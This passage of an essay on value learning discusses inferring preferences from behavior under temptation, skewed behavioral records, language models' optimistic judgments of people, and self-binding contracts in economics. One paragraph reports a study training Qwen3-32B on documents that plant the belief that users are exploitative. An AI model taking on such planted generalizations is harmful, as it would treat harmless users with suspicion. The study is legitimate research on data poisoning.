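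Under exponential discounting, the usual assumption in IRL, she would multiply by γ^t instead, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The later payment would then be worth 1.1γ times as much as the earlier one, however far away the two payments were, so her preference could never reverse. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) restates a result from the 1950s that exponential discounting is the only kind with this property.

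Preference reversals could also explain some of Caplan's evidence. A smoker who discounts the future steeply would respond to a gun to her head or a higher price at the counter, because both are immediate, but would barely respond to the risk of lung disease that may be decades away. Her sensitivity to incentives would then be a symptom of the problem, so it would not show that she has none.

Such a person's behavior depends on both the discount formula and how she treats her future choices. Skalse and Abate distinguish three types.

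- A resolute agent makes the plan that looks best at the start and sticks to it. She waits for the $110.
- A naive agent makes the plan that looks best at each moment and assumes that she will follow it. A month ahead she plans to wait, but on the day she takes the $100.
- A sophisticated agent correctly predicts her later choices and picks what is best given those choices. She knows that she will take the $100 and plans around it, perhaps by paying someone to bind her.

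The three types behave identically when an agent discounts exponentially, but they can behave differently when it discounts hyperbolically, as in Skalse and Abate's example of a gym membership. Skalse and Abate do not try to determine which type best describes people.

### Inferring preferences from lapses

Evans and colleagues included both naive and sophisticated agents in the model of Alice, who gives in to the donut store, and Beth, who walks around it. The agents choose with some randomness, as in the Boltzmann model, and discount utility d steps away by a factor of 1/(1 + kd). The two types differ only in how they predict their own later choices. A naive agent keeps discounting from today's point of view, while a sophisticated agent resets d to zero for the later step, because that step will then be the present.

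The program starts with a range of possible agents that differ in their utilities, beliefs, impatience, randomness and type. It then uses Bayes' rule to work out which of them would probably have taken the observed route. Each restaurant has one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be tempting without being good overall.

The donut store has two branches, and Alice ends up in the one farther from her starting point. If she had wanted a donut all along, she should have gone to the nearer branch, and if she had wanted the cafe, she should have kept walking. The program therefore infers that she is either choosing very randomly or naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donut, or she would not have headed for it, but not by enough to resist the donut. It is hard to explain why she walked most of the way to the cafe if she only professed to want it.

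Evans and colleagues compared the program's inferences with those of people. In one experiment, 120 subjects first saw the agent go to the cafe twice and then judged several explanations of Alice's or Beth's route. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding it highest for Beth. In another, 31 people explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's without any background. More often than temptation, they suggested that Alice did not know about the nearer branch or liked the farther one better, or that Beth had hoped to eat at a noodle shop that turned out to be closed. The program also ranked such explanations above temptation. So people and the program rarely infer akrasia from a single lapse unless they already know something about what the person wants.

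The third experiment returned to the three outings in which the agent chose donuts twice and the cafe once. The program assigned a probability of 0.59 (plus or minus 0.05) to the agent preferring the cafe, and this figure rose when the researchers gave very random choices a lower prior probability. Of 50 human subjects, 54 percent (plus or minus 7 points) inferred the same preference. That range includes an even split, so the result is weak evidence that people tend to infer a preference for the cafe. It is better evidence that people do not simply count choices, since a count would have favored donuts two to one.

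Agreement with human judges does not show that the inference is correct, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority. In their model, the agent "prefers" the option with the higher utility before discounting. A cynic who equated the agent's preference with whatever she values most at the moment of choice would interpret the same outings differently.

*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) models temptation as a conflict within one person between a fast, automatic system 1 and a slow, deliberate system 2. For a person on a diet, a donut is worth 1 to system 1 and −1 to system 2, while a kale smoothie is worth 0 to system 1 and 1 to system 2. System 2 makes the choice but incurs a control cost, ψ, for each unit of reward it denies system 1.

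Suppose ψ is 3. If the person is choosing a snack for now, the smoothie is worth 1 − 3 = −2 and the donut −1, so she eats the donut. If she is choosing for tomorrow, each system discounts the future at its own rate. With Peysakhovich's rates of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, the smoothie is worth 0.99 − 3 × 0.6 = −0.81 and the donut −0.99, so she chooses the smoothie.

Peysakhovich then placed simulated agents of this kind on a grid with a donut and a smoothie, and gave an ordinary IRL program many of their routes along with the true discount rates. Agents who started far away went around the donut to reach the smoothie, but those who started next to the donut ate it. The program modeled each agent as a single rational decision-maker, so it could fit these routes only by inferring that the agents like donuts. Given a choice between bringing a donut and bringing nothing, an assistant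 that relied on this inference would bring the donut, which leaves the person worse off by system 2's standard.

A program with the correct two-system model learned that only system 1 likes donuts. The agents came in two versions, which differed in whether system 1 foresees that system 2 will restrain it later. A program that wrongly assumed no foresight made the same mistake as ordinary IRL, even though its model had two systems. Wrongly assuming foresight was less serious, and the program still ranked the two snacks correctly.

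According to Peysakhovich, a two-system model can identify whether an intervention makes a person better or worse off if we assume that system 2's utility is her true utility. He counts this as an advantage over hyperbolic models, in which one must first ask which day's self matters, but it is an advantage only for someone who already accepts that assumption. Emily's restlessness would presumably belong to system 1, so an assistant built on this model would have helped her stay in chemistry.

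### How much ambiguity remains

Even with the right model of temptation, a learner can infer only so much from behavior. Skalse and Abate consider a learner that knows exactly how a person discounts and has unlimited data on what she does. They find that, in nearly every environment, it still couldn't work out the best policy for someone with the same rewards who discounts differently, such as someone who weighs her future consistently. Unless the two ways of discounting treat the first step of delay alike, every reward function has an alternative that produces exactly the same behavior but has a different best policy under the other way of discounting.

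A two-step example shows how this happens. Smoking gives some pleasure now and does some harm a day later, while abstaining is worth 0. The smoker discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. The table gives the value of smoking under two reward functions.

| Pleasure | Harm a day later | Value when she chooses on the spot | Value if the harm counts in full | Value when she decides a day ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
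| 3 | 2 | 3 − 2/2 = +2 | 3 − 2 = +1 | 3/2 − 2/3 = +0.83 |
| 10 | 16 | 10 − 16/2 = +2 | 10 − 16 = −6 | 10/2 − 16/3 = −0.33 |

At the moment of choice, smoking is worth +2 to her under both reward functions, so a record of her smoking doesn't show which one is hers. If the harm counts in full, smoking is better under the first reward function and abstaining is better under the second. An assistant that wants to act on her undiscounted interests therefore cannot tell from the record which is better for her.

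Her conduct is still informative despite the theorem, because her smoking rules out many reward functions, such as one with a pleasure of 1 and a harm of 10. Under the naive and sophisticated models, all the remaining functions agree on how she compares her available actions at each point, so they predict her behavior well enough in the same setting. The same ambiguity arises between two exponential discounters with different rates, so it is not specific to hyperbolic discounting. The proof assumes that every sequence of choices ends after a limited number of steps.

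Skalse and Abate's result also concerns one environment at a time. They cite earlier work by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch on reducing the ambiguity for exponential discounters by observing the same person in several environments. Advance choices might help in a similar way. As the last column of the table shows, a smoker deciding a day ahead would choose to smoke under the first reward function and to abstain under the second, so the learner could infer from her decision which one she has. But this works only if the learner assumes that deciding in advance brings no reward of its own. If she might have signed her contract for the pleasure of feeling virtuous, the learner can't rule out either reward function.

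## How skewed records of behavior lead to cynical conclusions

Even a learner with the right model of temptation will misjudge people if it learns from an unrepresentative sample of their behavior. According to the fifth premise of the case for commitments, the record of human conduct overrepresents bad behavior, so value learners should tend to conclude cynically that people value selfish or harmful ends.

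People who discuss AI alignment online often voice a similar worry, that AI systems will learn what we do and not our ideals, as children copy their parents' behavior and ignore their advice. This worry conflates two possibilities. People may really fall short of their ideals, which an accurate record would show, or the record may make them look worse than they are, as the fifth premise asserts.

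A record of behavior can mislead a learner because of which acts it contains, the situations people were in when they acted, or what the learner assumes about their motives. Each problem needs a different correction.

### Which acts reach the record

Suppose people in a town have 10,000 dealings with one another in a year, such as sales, loans and favors, and 2 percent are dishonest. Half of the dishonest dealings leave a written trace, perhaps a court file or an angry review, but only 1 percent of the honest ones do. The record then contains 100 dishonest dealings and 98 honest ones. A learner that treated this record as a fair sample would estimate that about half of the town's dealings are dishonest.

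A longer record would not help, because ten million dealings would produce the same proportions. The learner needs to know the recording ratio r, which is how many times as likely a dishonest dealing is to enter the record as an honest one. If s is the dishonest share of the record, the dishonest share of all dealings is

d = s / (s + r(1 − s))

In this town r is 50. The table gives the learner's conclusion if it assumes other ratios.

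| Assumed recording ratio | Inferred share of dishonest dealings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% |
| 10 | 9.3% |
| 50 | 2.0% |
| 200 | 0.5% |

A learner that assumes a ratio of 200 concludes that the town is more honest than it is. All four rows fit the record equally well, so the learner has to get the ratio from other evidence. For example, an auditor could follow 1,000 randomly chosen dealings and find about 20 dishonest ones.

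A defender of commitments would rather correct the cynical inference by pointing to the town's law against fraud. But the town might pass the same law whether 2 percent or 50 percent of dealings were dishonest. Legislators also respond mainly to things that go wrong, so statutes cover theft at length but not the return of borrowed ladders. The law may be good evidence of what people think of fraud, but it can't replace an audit of how people actually behave. A skewed record of behavior is a reason to measure the skew, but it doesn't by itself justify giving laws more weight.

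Writing can also make people look better than they are. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) reports that language models tend to give simulated people the jobs that people aspire to, and uses Google Books word counts to link this to the prominence of high-status roles in print. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) points out that editors remove mistakes in reasoning from books and articles before anyone trains a model on them. Court files therefore tend to make people look worse while edited books tend to make them look better, and a learner that uses both can't assume that the combined record makes people look worse than they are.

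### How the situation changes what people do

In the dictator game, one participant receives some money and decides how much of it to share with another, who has no say. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2023), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, collected 108 such experiments from 12 countries. In the 94 ordinary ones, dictators gave away 30.6 percent of the money on average. In eight others, dictators could also take money from the other participant, and average giving was negative.

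Wording alone can change how generously people act. In six dictator-game experiments with identical payoffs, participants could either keep everything or give it all away. Only 5 percent gave it away when the instructions described giving as "boosting" the other person, compared with 29 percent when they described keeping everything as "stealing."

A learner that saw only the games in which players could take from others might conclude that people are greedy, while one that saw only the ordinary games might find them fairly generous. Both records could be complete, so adjusting for missing acts would not reconcile them. The learner would have to include the situation in its behavioral model and find out how often people face each kind of choice outside the laboratory. Shopping raises the same difficulty. Someone may buy the cheaper, more polluting product because her purchase alone would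 change nothing.

### What platforms learn from clicks

Online platforms record behavior in situations they designed. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host whose guest has nearly emptied a bowl of chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

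Their model, like Peysakhovich's, divides a user into an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2, and counts system 2's preferences as the user's own. When a post appeals to system 1, the user automatically continues to the next one. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. Suppose system 2 wants ten posts on average. Each of those is worth 2 to it, any further posts are worth nothing, and the time each post takes is worth 1. The outcome then depends on how often posts appeal to system 1.

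| Chance that a post appeals to system 1 | Average posts per visit | Net value of the visit to system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | +10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | +9 |
| 0.9 | 19 | +1 |
| 0.95 | 29 | −9 |

A platform that treated longer visits as a sign of satisfaction would keep moving down this table. In the last row, system 2 foresees that a visit will leave the user worse off, and the user stops coming, so the model also accounts for heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts. A visit of 19 posts could equally come from someone who wanted all 19 and gained 19 from them, so the length of the visit doesn't distinguish the two users. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform cares only about its users' happiness, so the harm in their model comes entirely from a mistaken inference.

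In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured the gap between what users click on and what they say they want on Twitter, now called X. In February 2023, they recruited 806 users in the United States and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of them. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting which ones the user would reply to, share or linger over. For comparison, the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then answered questions about all of these tweets, in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like them.

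The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the chronological one. Differences are given in standard deviations, which measure how much the chronological tweets varied.

| Measure | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
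| Reader's opinion of political opponents afterward | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm kept people on the site longer. A learner that inferred preferences from time and clicks would conclude that users like angry political tweets, although they said they would rather see fewer of the political tweets the algorithm chose. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection of tweets in general, so their behavior and stated preferences conflicted mostly over politics. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users as a whole. Because answering a survey required no sacrifice, someone who distrusts stated preferences could dismiss their answers as attempts to sound respectable.

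### Assuming the worst about motives

Two learners with the same complete record of behavior can still disagree about why people acted as they did. A cynic who says that a drinker simply prefers alcohol to his family is making an assumption about motives, and so is anyone who says that donors give for the tax deduction.

Such assumptions can produce evidence that seems to support them. Miller (2001), in *The norm of self-interest*, proposes that people in Western cultures believe self-interest both is and ought to be a powerful motive, and that they therefore speak and act as if material gain mattered more to them than it does. A donor who gave out of pity might mention the tax deduction because it sounds more sensible, and the smoker might even tell her friends that she signed her contract to save money. If Miller is right, asking people for their reasons would not always correct a cynical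 reading of their conduct, because the reasons they give also overstate their self-interest.

People also overestimate how selfish others are. Miller and Ratner reported this in 1998, and *Self-interest Is Overestimated* (Brick and colleagues, 2021) confirmed it in two replications with 800 people in the United States and 799 in Britain. The entry in FORRT's replication database, *The disparity between the actual and assumed power of self-interest*, lists the two findings that were replicated. Participants overestimated how much payment would affect other people's willingness to give blood, and how much smoking affects people's views on smoking policy. An observer who made the same mistake, assuming that smokers must oppose smoking bans, would be too quick to call a smoker's vote for a smoking ban insincere.

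### How language models judge people

Large language models are trained on court files, novels, angry reviews and economics textbooks, so they can show what a learner concludes from the uncorrected record. Liu and colleagues asked several models to predict how people would choose between gambles, using 9,831 problems with known human choices. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff, while people's actual choices correlated at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions were closer to human choices when Liu and colleagues asked it to predict what monkeys would choose.

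Overestimating people's rationality can lead to a worse opinion of their values. An assistant that assumes the smoker is rational would conclude that she wants to smoke, rather than that she lapsed. In a second task, models inferred what people wanted from their choices. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human judges, who also tend to treat others as rational. A person checking the smoker's assistant might therefore make the same error and fail to notice it.

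The models tend to overestimate how generous people are. Capraro and colleagues gave GPT-4 the instructions from their dictator games and asked it to estimate what 1,000 people would do. It predicted average giving of 42.4 percent in the ordinary games, about 12 points too high, and overestimated giving in 74 of the 94 experiments. It predicted that 21.6 percent of people would give everything and 22.3 percent would give nothing, but the actual figures were 8.5 percent and 34.7 percent. *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability to predict* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2025) found the same "optimistic bias" in GPT-4o.

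Newer models' descriptions of at least one kind of person, someone who reports a colleague's fraud, are also charitable. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) used a story about a physician who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. When the physician reported the fraud, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 all attributed less self-interest, less intent to harm and more concern for others to the physician than human readers did. Five models from other developers gave broadly similar results.

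Another, similar story was about an insurance employee. When people explained the employee's conduct in their own words, 8.5 to 16.3 percent of them, depending on the version, mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues. Google's Gemma 4 12B mentioned such a wish in at most 1 percent of its answers. After Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, that rose to between 55 and 93 percent. So the model can attribute malice, but it seldom does so without an explicit reason.

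Wu and Shi also examined Gemma with linear probes, simple detectors trained to recognize a motive in the model's internal activity. They found little malice, so the model was not withholding a harsh judgment. But it rated duty and concern for others higher than its internal activity suggested. Training it to speak more frankly might reduce the extra praise but would not add the suspicion it lacks.

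Capraro and colleagues could compare predictions about the dictator games with what people did, but Wu and Shi could only compare a model's guesses about a fictional physician with people's guesses. If people overestimate self-interest, as Miller and Ratner found, the models' guesses could be more accurate. The models' ratings were also not always favorable. Gemma rated a physician who kept silent lower than people did on every motive, including the good ones.

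Some of the models' optimism may come from being trained, after they learn to continue text, to give answers people approve of. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model without this further training and a version with it. In bargaining, persuasion and other games that last several rounds, the base model predicted human choices better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The further-trained models predicted better in one-shot games and in the opening rounds of longer ones, before anyone had been cheated or had a reason to retaliate. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the further training moves models toward behavior that people endorse and away from how people actually behave.

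Models show a similar gap when they play games themselves. People who pay into a shared pot usually contribute less as the rounds go by, but ten of the eleven language models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) did not reproduce this decline. These models tend to expect and display more cooperation than people show, which is the opposite of the error feared in forum discussions, where the worry is that AI will learn our practice and ignore our ideals.

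This optimism also makes it riskier to give commitments extra weight. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) suggests that models may put more weight on explicitly kind language than people do, and that people grow warier of it when serious money is at stake. Promises and preambles to laws often consist of such language. Telling a model with this bias to trust declarations more would strengthen the bias.

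Skewed text can make a model cynical. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of the model Qwen3-32B on articles and reports about how people use AI assistants. The documents described the same 1,625 tasks, but each copy was trained on a version that gave users a different main motive. The copy trained on documents about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78 percent of harmless requests, while no other copy did so for more than 2 percent. When documents of this kind made up 1 percent of the training text, the model endorsed their account of users 64.4 percent of the time, compared with 13.3 percent after training on ordinary web text alone.

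The experiment shows that a model will believe a false generalization about people after reading it repeatedly. Its documents presented exploitation as an established finding about most users, whereas newspapers report many frauds without saying that most people are fraudsters. The experiment didn't test whether a model would form such a generalization itself from a surplus of bad examples, as in the town with the lopsided court files. The results on generosity suggest that today's training doesn't usually lead models to do so.

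### When the unflattering inference is true

A learner that discounts every unpleasant finding will form a flattering view of people that may be as wrong as a cynical one. A large meta-study by Gerlach and colleagues, cited in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), found cheating rates of about 50 percent across common laboratory tasks, such as reporting a private die roll for money. The experimenters counted every participant, so newspapers' tendency to report bad news can't explain the figure.

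Cheating in the laboratory is real, but it happens in an odd situation, with small stakes and almost no chance of being caught. A more careful conclusion is that many people will cheat a little when it is safe. In experiments cited in the same review, only 2.5 and 3.5 percent lied as much as they could, so most of those who cheat seem to care about something besides the money.

Excessive optimism causes problems too. A charity that budgeted for GPT-4's 42 percent would run short. In another part of the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, models received $10 and could send some to a partner, who would get triple that amount and could return a share. Models trained on stories of helpful users still sent an average of $4.30 to a partner they had seen return little in ten earlier exchanges.

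One safeguard is to apply every correction to flattering evidence as well. If the learner adjusts for honest dealings that nobody wrote down, it should also adjust for frauds that nobody discovered. If it discounts a theft because the thief was desperate, it should also check whether a donor gave because the neighbors were watching.

More reflective evidence does not always produce a kinder result. Milli and colleagues built a third timeline for each Twitter user from the tweets that the user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's selection, but nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own political side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user, half of them picked by the algorithm, so a larger pool might have given users more civil opponents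 to choose. Still, a learner that ignored these users' clicks and relied on their considered answers could reasonably conclude that many of them don't mind seeing their opponents insulted.

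## What binding oneself reveals in economic theory

In standard economic theory, nobody has a reason to pay for fewer options, because a person can ignore an option she doesn't want. The smoker's contract, which only adds a penalty for smoking, does not fit this theory. One possible explanation is the third premise of the case for commitments, that someone who gives something up to bind herself shows which side of her inner conflict she endorses. Economists have modeled self-binding since the 1950s, and their models support this inference for some people and some motives but not for others.

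### Why people pay for fewer options

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who plans her spending years ahead will follow the plan if nothing unexpected happens. She generally won't unless she discounts exponentially. If she notices that she keeps abandoning her plans, she can precommit or settle for the best plan that she will actually carry out. Strotz gave everyday examples of precommitment, such as Christmas clubs, which were savings plans that paid little interest but made people save for the holidays. He also chose to receive his own salary over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest he could have used.

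Strotz was puzzled that people don't precommit more often. He thought the reason was that people are uncertain about what they will want later and what opportunities will come up, so they also give something up to keep their options open.

Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, described people who act as if two selves took turns in command. Someone who expects to want to watch a film tonight normally makes sure that her hotel room has a television, but a person at odds with herself asks for a room without one, perhaps even paying extra, because she expects to want the film. Her two selves are never present together, so they can hardly bargain and instead resort to tactics such as keeping no liquor in the house.

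Many economists now model this conflict with a formula that David Laibson used in 1997 to show why people who foresee their own impatience may lock their savings away:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is the utility a person experiences now, u₁ is the utility one period later, and so on. The number δ is an ordinary exponential discount factor, while β, which lies between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of all future utility. If β is 1, the person discounts exponentially. Suppose that β is 1/2, δ is 1, and exercise lowers her utility by 16 on the day and raises it by 30 the day after. Exercising today is worth −16 + ½(30) = −1, but a plan to exercise tomorrow is worth ½(−16 + 30) = +7, so she will always want to start tomorrow.

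O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) report in *Present Bias* that many researchers believe this formula captures the psychology better than a hyperbolic curve does, though they concede that few studies have compared the two directly. Under either formula, people have a reason to bind themselves.

### What a gym contract reveals

The gym example from Skalse and Abate shows what an observer can learn from such a contract. Their agent, whom we will call Dana, discounts rewards t steps away by a factor of 1/(1 + t). Joining the gym gives her a reward of −1 now, exercising gives −16 one step later, and the benefit of exercise gives 30 one step after that. Going home gives 0.

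Joining and exercising, valued in advance: −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1

Exercising, valued when the time comes: −16 + 30/2 = −1

Dana is sophisticated, so she foresees that if she joined, she would then go home and be left with −1, and she never joins. Omar is like her except that he cares little for fitness and would get a benefit of only 10. Joining and exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10/3, or about −5.7, to him, so he doesn't join either. A learner that saw only their behavior could not tell them apart.

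Now suppose the gym offers a binding contract that requires anyone who joins to exercise. Dana can get +1 instead of 0, so she would pay up to 1 for the contract on top of the cost of joining. Omar would refuse it even if it were free.

If the learner knows how a sophisticated person discounts, it can infer even more from her signature. Let B be her benefit from exercise. She wants the contract only if −9 + B/3 is positive, so B must be above 27. She needs it only if −16 + B/2 is negative, so B must be below 32, since above that she would exercise without a contract. If she pays for the contract, B must therefore lie between 27 and 32.

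Someone who discounts exponentially never pays. With a discount factor of γ, joining and exercising is worth

−1 + γ(−16 + γB)

The expression in parentheses is what exercising will be worth to her when the time comes. If it is positive, she will exercise anyway, and the contract adds nothing. If it is negative, she doesn't want anyone to make her exercise. A naive person with Dana's preferences doesn't pay for the contract either, because she expects to exercise without it. She joins, goes home instead of exercising, and ends up worse off than if she had never joined.

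| Person | Benefit from exercise | What the person does without a contract | Most the person would pay for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana: hyperbolic, sophisticated | 30 | Stays home | 1 |
| Omar: hyperbolic, sophisticated | 10 | Stays home | Nothing |
| Hyperbolic, naive | 30 | Joins, then skips the exercise | Nothing |
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 30 | Joins and exercises | Nothing |

The smoker's contract relies on a penalty instead of force, and a penalty could work at the gym too. When the time comes, exercising is only 1 worse for Dana than going home, so any forfeit above 1, payable on the spot, would make her exercise. She would expect never to pay it. The size of a forfeit therefore depends on how much temptation a person expects, so the smoker's $500 is a poor measure of how much she values quitting. Her willingness to risk any forfeit is better evidence, because Omar would refuse one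 of any size, since he would end up either paying it or exercising and being worse off for it.

Someone who underestimates her temptation may agree to a forfeit that is too small, then skip the exercise and pay it. So a failed test in June wouldn't show that the smoker signed insincerely.

### Why the absence of a contract says little

Three of the four people in the table would pay nothing for the contract, but only one of them, Omar, cares little for fitness. Even Dana might refuse it if she were less certain about the future. Suppose she has a chance q of spraining an ankle, which would add 30 to the cost of exercising, and the contract makes no exception for injuries. The contract is then worth 1 − 15q to her, so she refuses it if q is above 1 in 15, or about 7 percent.

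Other people are impatient for reasons that give them no wish to bind themselves. In *Intertemporal Choice*, Ericson and Laibson (2018) list several, such as not seeing the future clearly enough or doubting that a promised reward will arrive. A contract would not improve the foresight of a smoker who can't picture lung disease. Ericson and Laibson also mention that some people might enjoy resisting temptation and would rather keep the tempting option available.

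*Don't Let Me Do That!* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2012) reviews simulations of learners that combine many exponential discounters, each with a different rate. Two such learners could have almost identical hyperbolic discount curves and still differ completely in whether they precommitted, because they valued very distant rewards differently. A difference of this kind would be hard to detect in people.

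A signature is therefore much stronger evidence than its absence. Suppose that 20 percent of people who value fitness would sign the gym contract, and that 1 percent of those who don't would sign it by mistake. A signature then multiplies the odds that someone values fitness by 20, while its absence multiplies them by 80/99, or about 0.81. This weakens Caplan's argument from the low demand for commitment contracts, because these models also predict low demand if most addicts who want to quit are naive or uncertain.

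### Temptation without a change of mind

Dana binds herself because her preferences will change. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed in 2001 that a person may want fewer options even if her preferences never change. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, explains their theory with the example of an apple and a brownie.

The theory concerns preferences over menus, which are sets of options from which a person will choose later. In standard theory, adding a worse option to a menu makes no difference. Gul and Pesendorfer allow it to do harm. If someone prefers menu A to menu B, a menu that combines them can be as good as A, as bad as B, or anywhere in between. From this and some standard assumptions they derive a formula for the value of a menu:

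V(menu) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Both maxima are taken over all the options on the menu. The function u measures how good an option is when it is the only one available, and v measures how strongly it tempts the person. She chooses the option with the highest u + v. If she passes over a more tempting option, her cost of self-control is the v of the most tempting option minus the v of the one she chose.

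Suppose that u is 10 for the apple and 4 for the brownie, and that the apple doesn't tempt her at all. The value of each menu then depends on how tempting the brownie is.

| Menu | Mildly tempting brownie (v = 3) | Very tempting brownie (v = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Apple only | 10 | 10 |
| Apple and brownie | 7 (she eats the apple) | 4 (she eats the brownie) |
| Brownie only | 4 | 4 |

In the middle column she eats the apple either way, but she would give up as much as 3 to have the brownie taken off the menu, because resisting it leaves her worse off by 3. Dana would never pay for a contract that left her actions unchanged. Toussaert points out that a smoking ban could benefit former smokers in this way, by making it less of a strain to stay off cigarettes. So someone who votes for a ban may already be behaving as it requires.

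A learner can't tell from someone's ranking of the menus alone that she expects to resist the brownie. Someone who expects to give in half the time would also value the full menu at 7, the average of 10 and 4. To tell the two apart, the learner would have to know what each expects to eat.

On either theory, people who bind themselves to control temptation think they will be better off with the tempting option out of reach. But the theories disagree about whether giving in is a mistake when the option is within reach. In the last column, the woman who eats the brownie ends up with 4. Resisting it would have left her with 10 − 8 = 2, so eating it was her best choice. O'Donoghue and Rabin, by contrast, would judge a person's welfare by her long-run utility, which means setting β to 1. By that standard, giving in is a mistake whenever the delayed harm outweighs the pleasure.

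An assistant built on Gul and Pesendorfer's theory would help the smoker keep cigarettes out of the house, but might give her one if the craving became too strong. An assistant that used long-run utility would refuse, yet her contract supports both designs equally well.

### Other motives for binding oneself

All these inferences assume that people bind themselves to control themselves. In *Commitment Contracts*, Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009) tried to define a commitment device in one line but couldn't, because the definition depends on a person's motive as well as the terms of the arrangement. For example, a woman may buy the same season ticket to the opera either to make sure that she goes or to stop her husband from going to football games.

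People often bind themselves in order to influence others. Ericson and Laibson describe a general who burns the bridge behind her army so that the enemy knows her soldiers can't retreat. She doesn't value being trapped, and she may have no doubts about her courage. Someone who locks up her savings may be protecting them from relatives rather than from herself. Bryan and colleagues cite strong evidence from developing countries that people seek commitments because of bargaining with spouses, family and neighbors.

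The law makes it hard to bind oneself except through a promise to someone else. Schelling explains that a legal promise needs a recipient, and that a person who makes a promise to herself can release herself whenever she likes. In the United States, someone who checks into a weight-loss clinic cannot authorize the clinic to hold her when she asks to leave. But she can join the army if she wants discipline, because the army has its own interest in keeping her. A value-learning system given many contracts would therefore find mostly bargains between people, which are evidence of what they wanted from each other.

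Some people bind themselves to show off, and others do it under pressure. Schelling suspected that young people liked tattoos because they were permanent, which made getting one an act of daring. He also described a Los Angeles judge who offered probation instead of six months in jail to a mother convicted of welfare fraud, if she agreed to be sterilized. He feared that if the law made it easy for people to bind themselves, employers, parole boards and spouses would start to demand it.

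Pressure or payment can make a signature badly misleading. Omar would lose about 5.7 by signing the gym contract, but he would sign it if his employer offered him a bonus worth 6 to him. A learner whose data included the signature but not the bonus would infer that his benefit from exercise was between 27 and 32, when it is only 10. The smoker's contract would be similarly weak evidence if she had signed it for cheaper insurance.

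Some behavior only looks like self-binding. People who buy snacks in small packages may be rationing themselves, but O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that they may instead keep wrongly expecting not to want more at home. Investments that lock money away usually pay a higher return, so even someone who sees no need for self-control has a reason to choose them.

### Why the earlier self should speak for the person

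Even a contract that someone signs freely and only to control herself may not show what she endorses. Animals have precommitted in experiments, and Kurth-Nelson and Redish say that nobody knows how much precommitment depends on insight. It could be a habit learned because it was rewarded before. And if the person did think it over, her signature shows what she wanted when she signed, but we would still need a reason to give that more weight than what she wants later.

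Bryan and colleagues give the example of Rachel, a runner about to start a ten-mile training session. She signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. Before the run she thinks the benefit is worth the effort, and during it she thinks the opposite. The contract benefits her only if it makes her run and her first judgment was correct. But she probably knows more about the effort during the run, since people forget pain. Her choices alone don't show which judgment is better informed.

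Strotz thought that a person over time was like a series of different people, so the question of what "the consumer" wants had no clear answer. As a practical rule, he still suggested trusting people's decisions about their own future as long as that future starts a couple of years from now. Hyperbolic discounting gives a reason for this rule. When Dana is at the gym, she gives the effort of exercise a weight of 1 and the benefit a weight of 1/2. If she decided 100 steps ahead, the weights would be 1/101 and 1/102, which are nearly equal, so her impatience would hardly distort the comparison.

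Distance is less helpful when people's values change. Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) quotes a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a young Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he tells her, and if he loses them, he wants her to think that he no longer exists.

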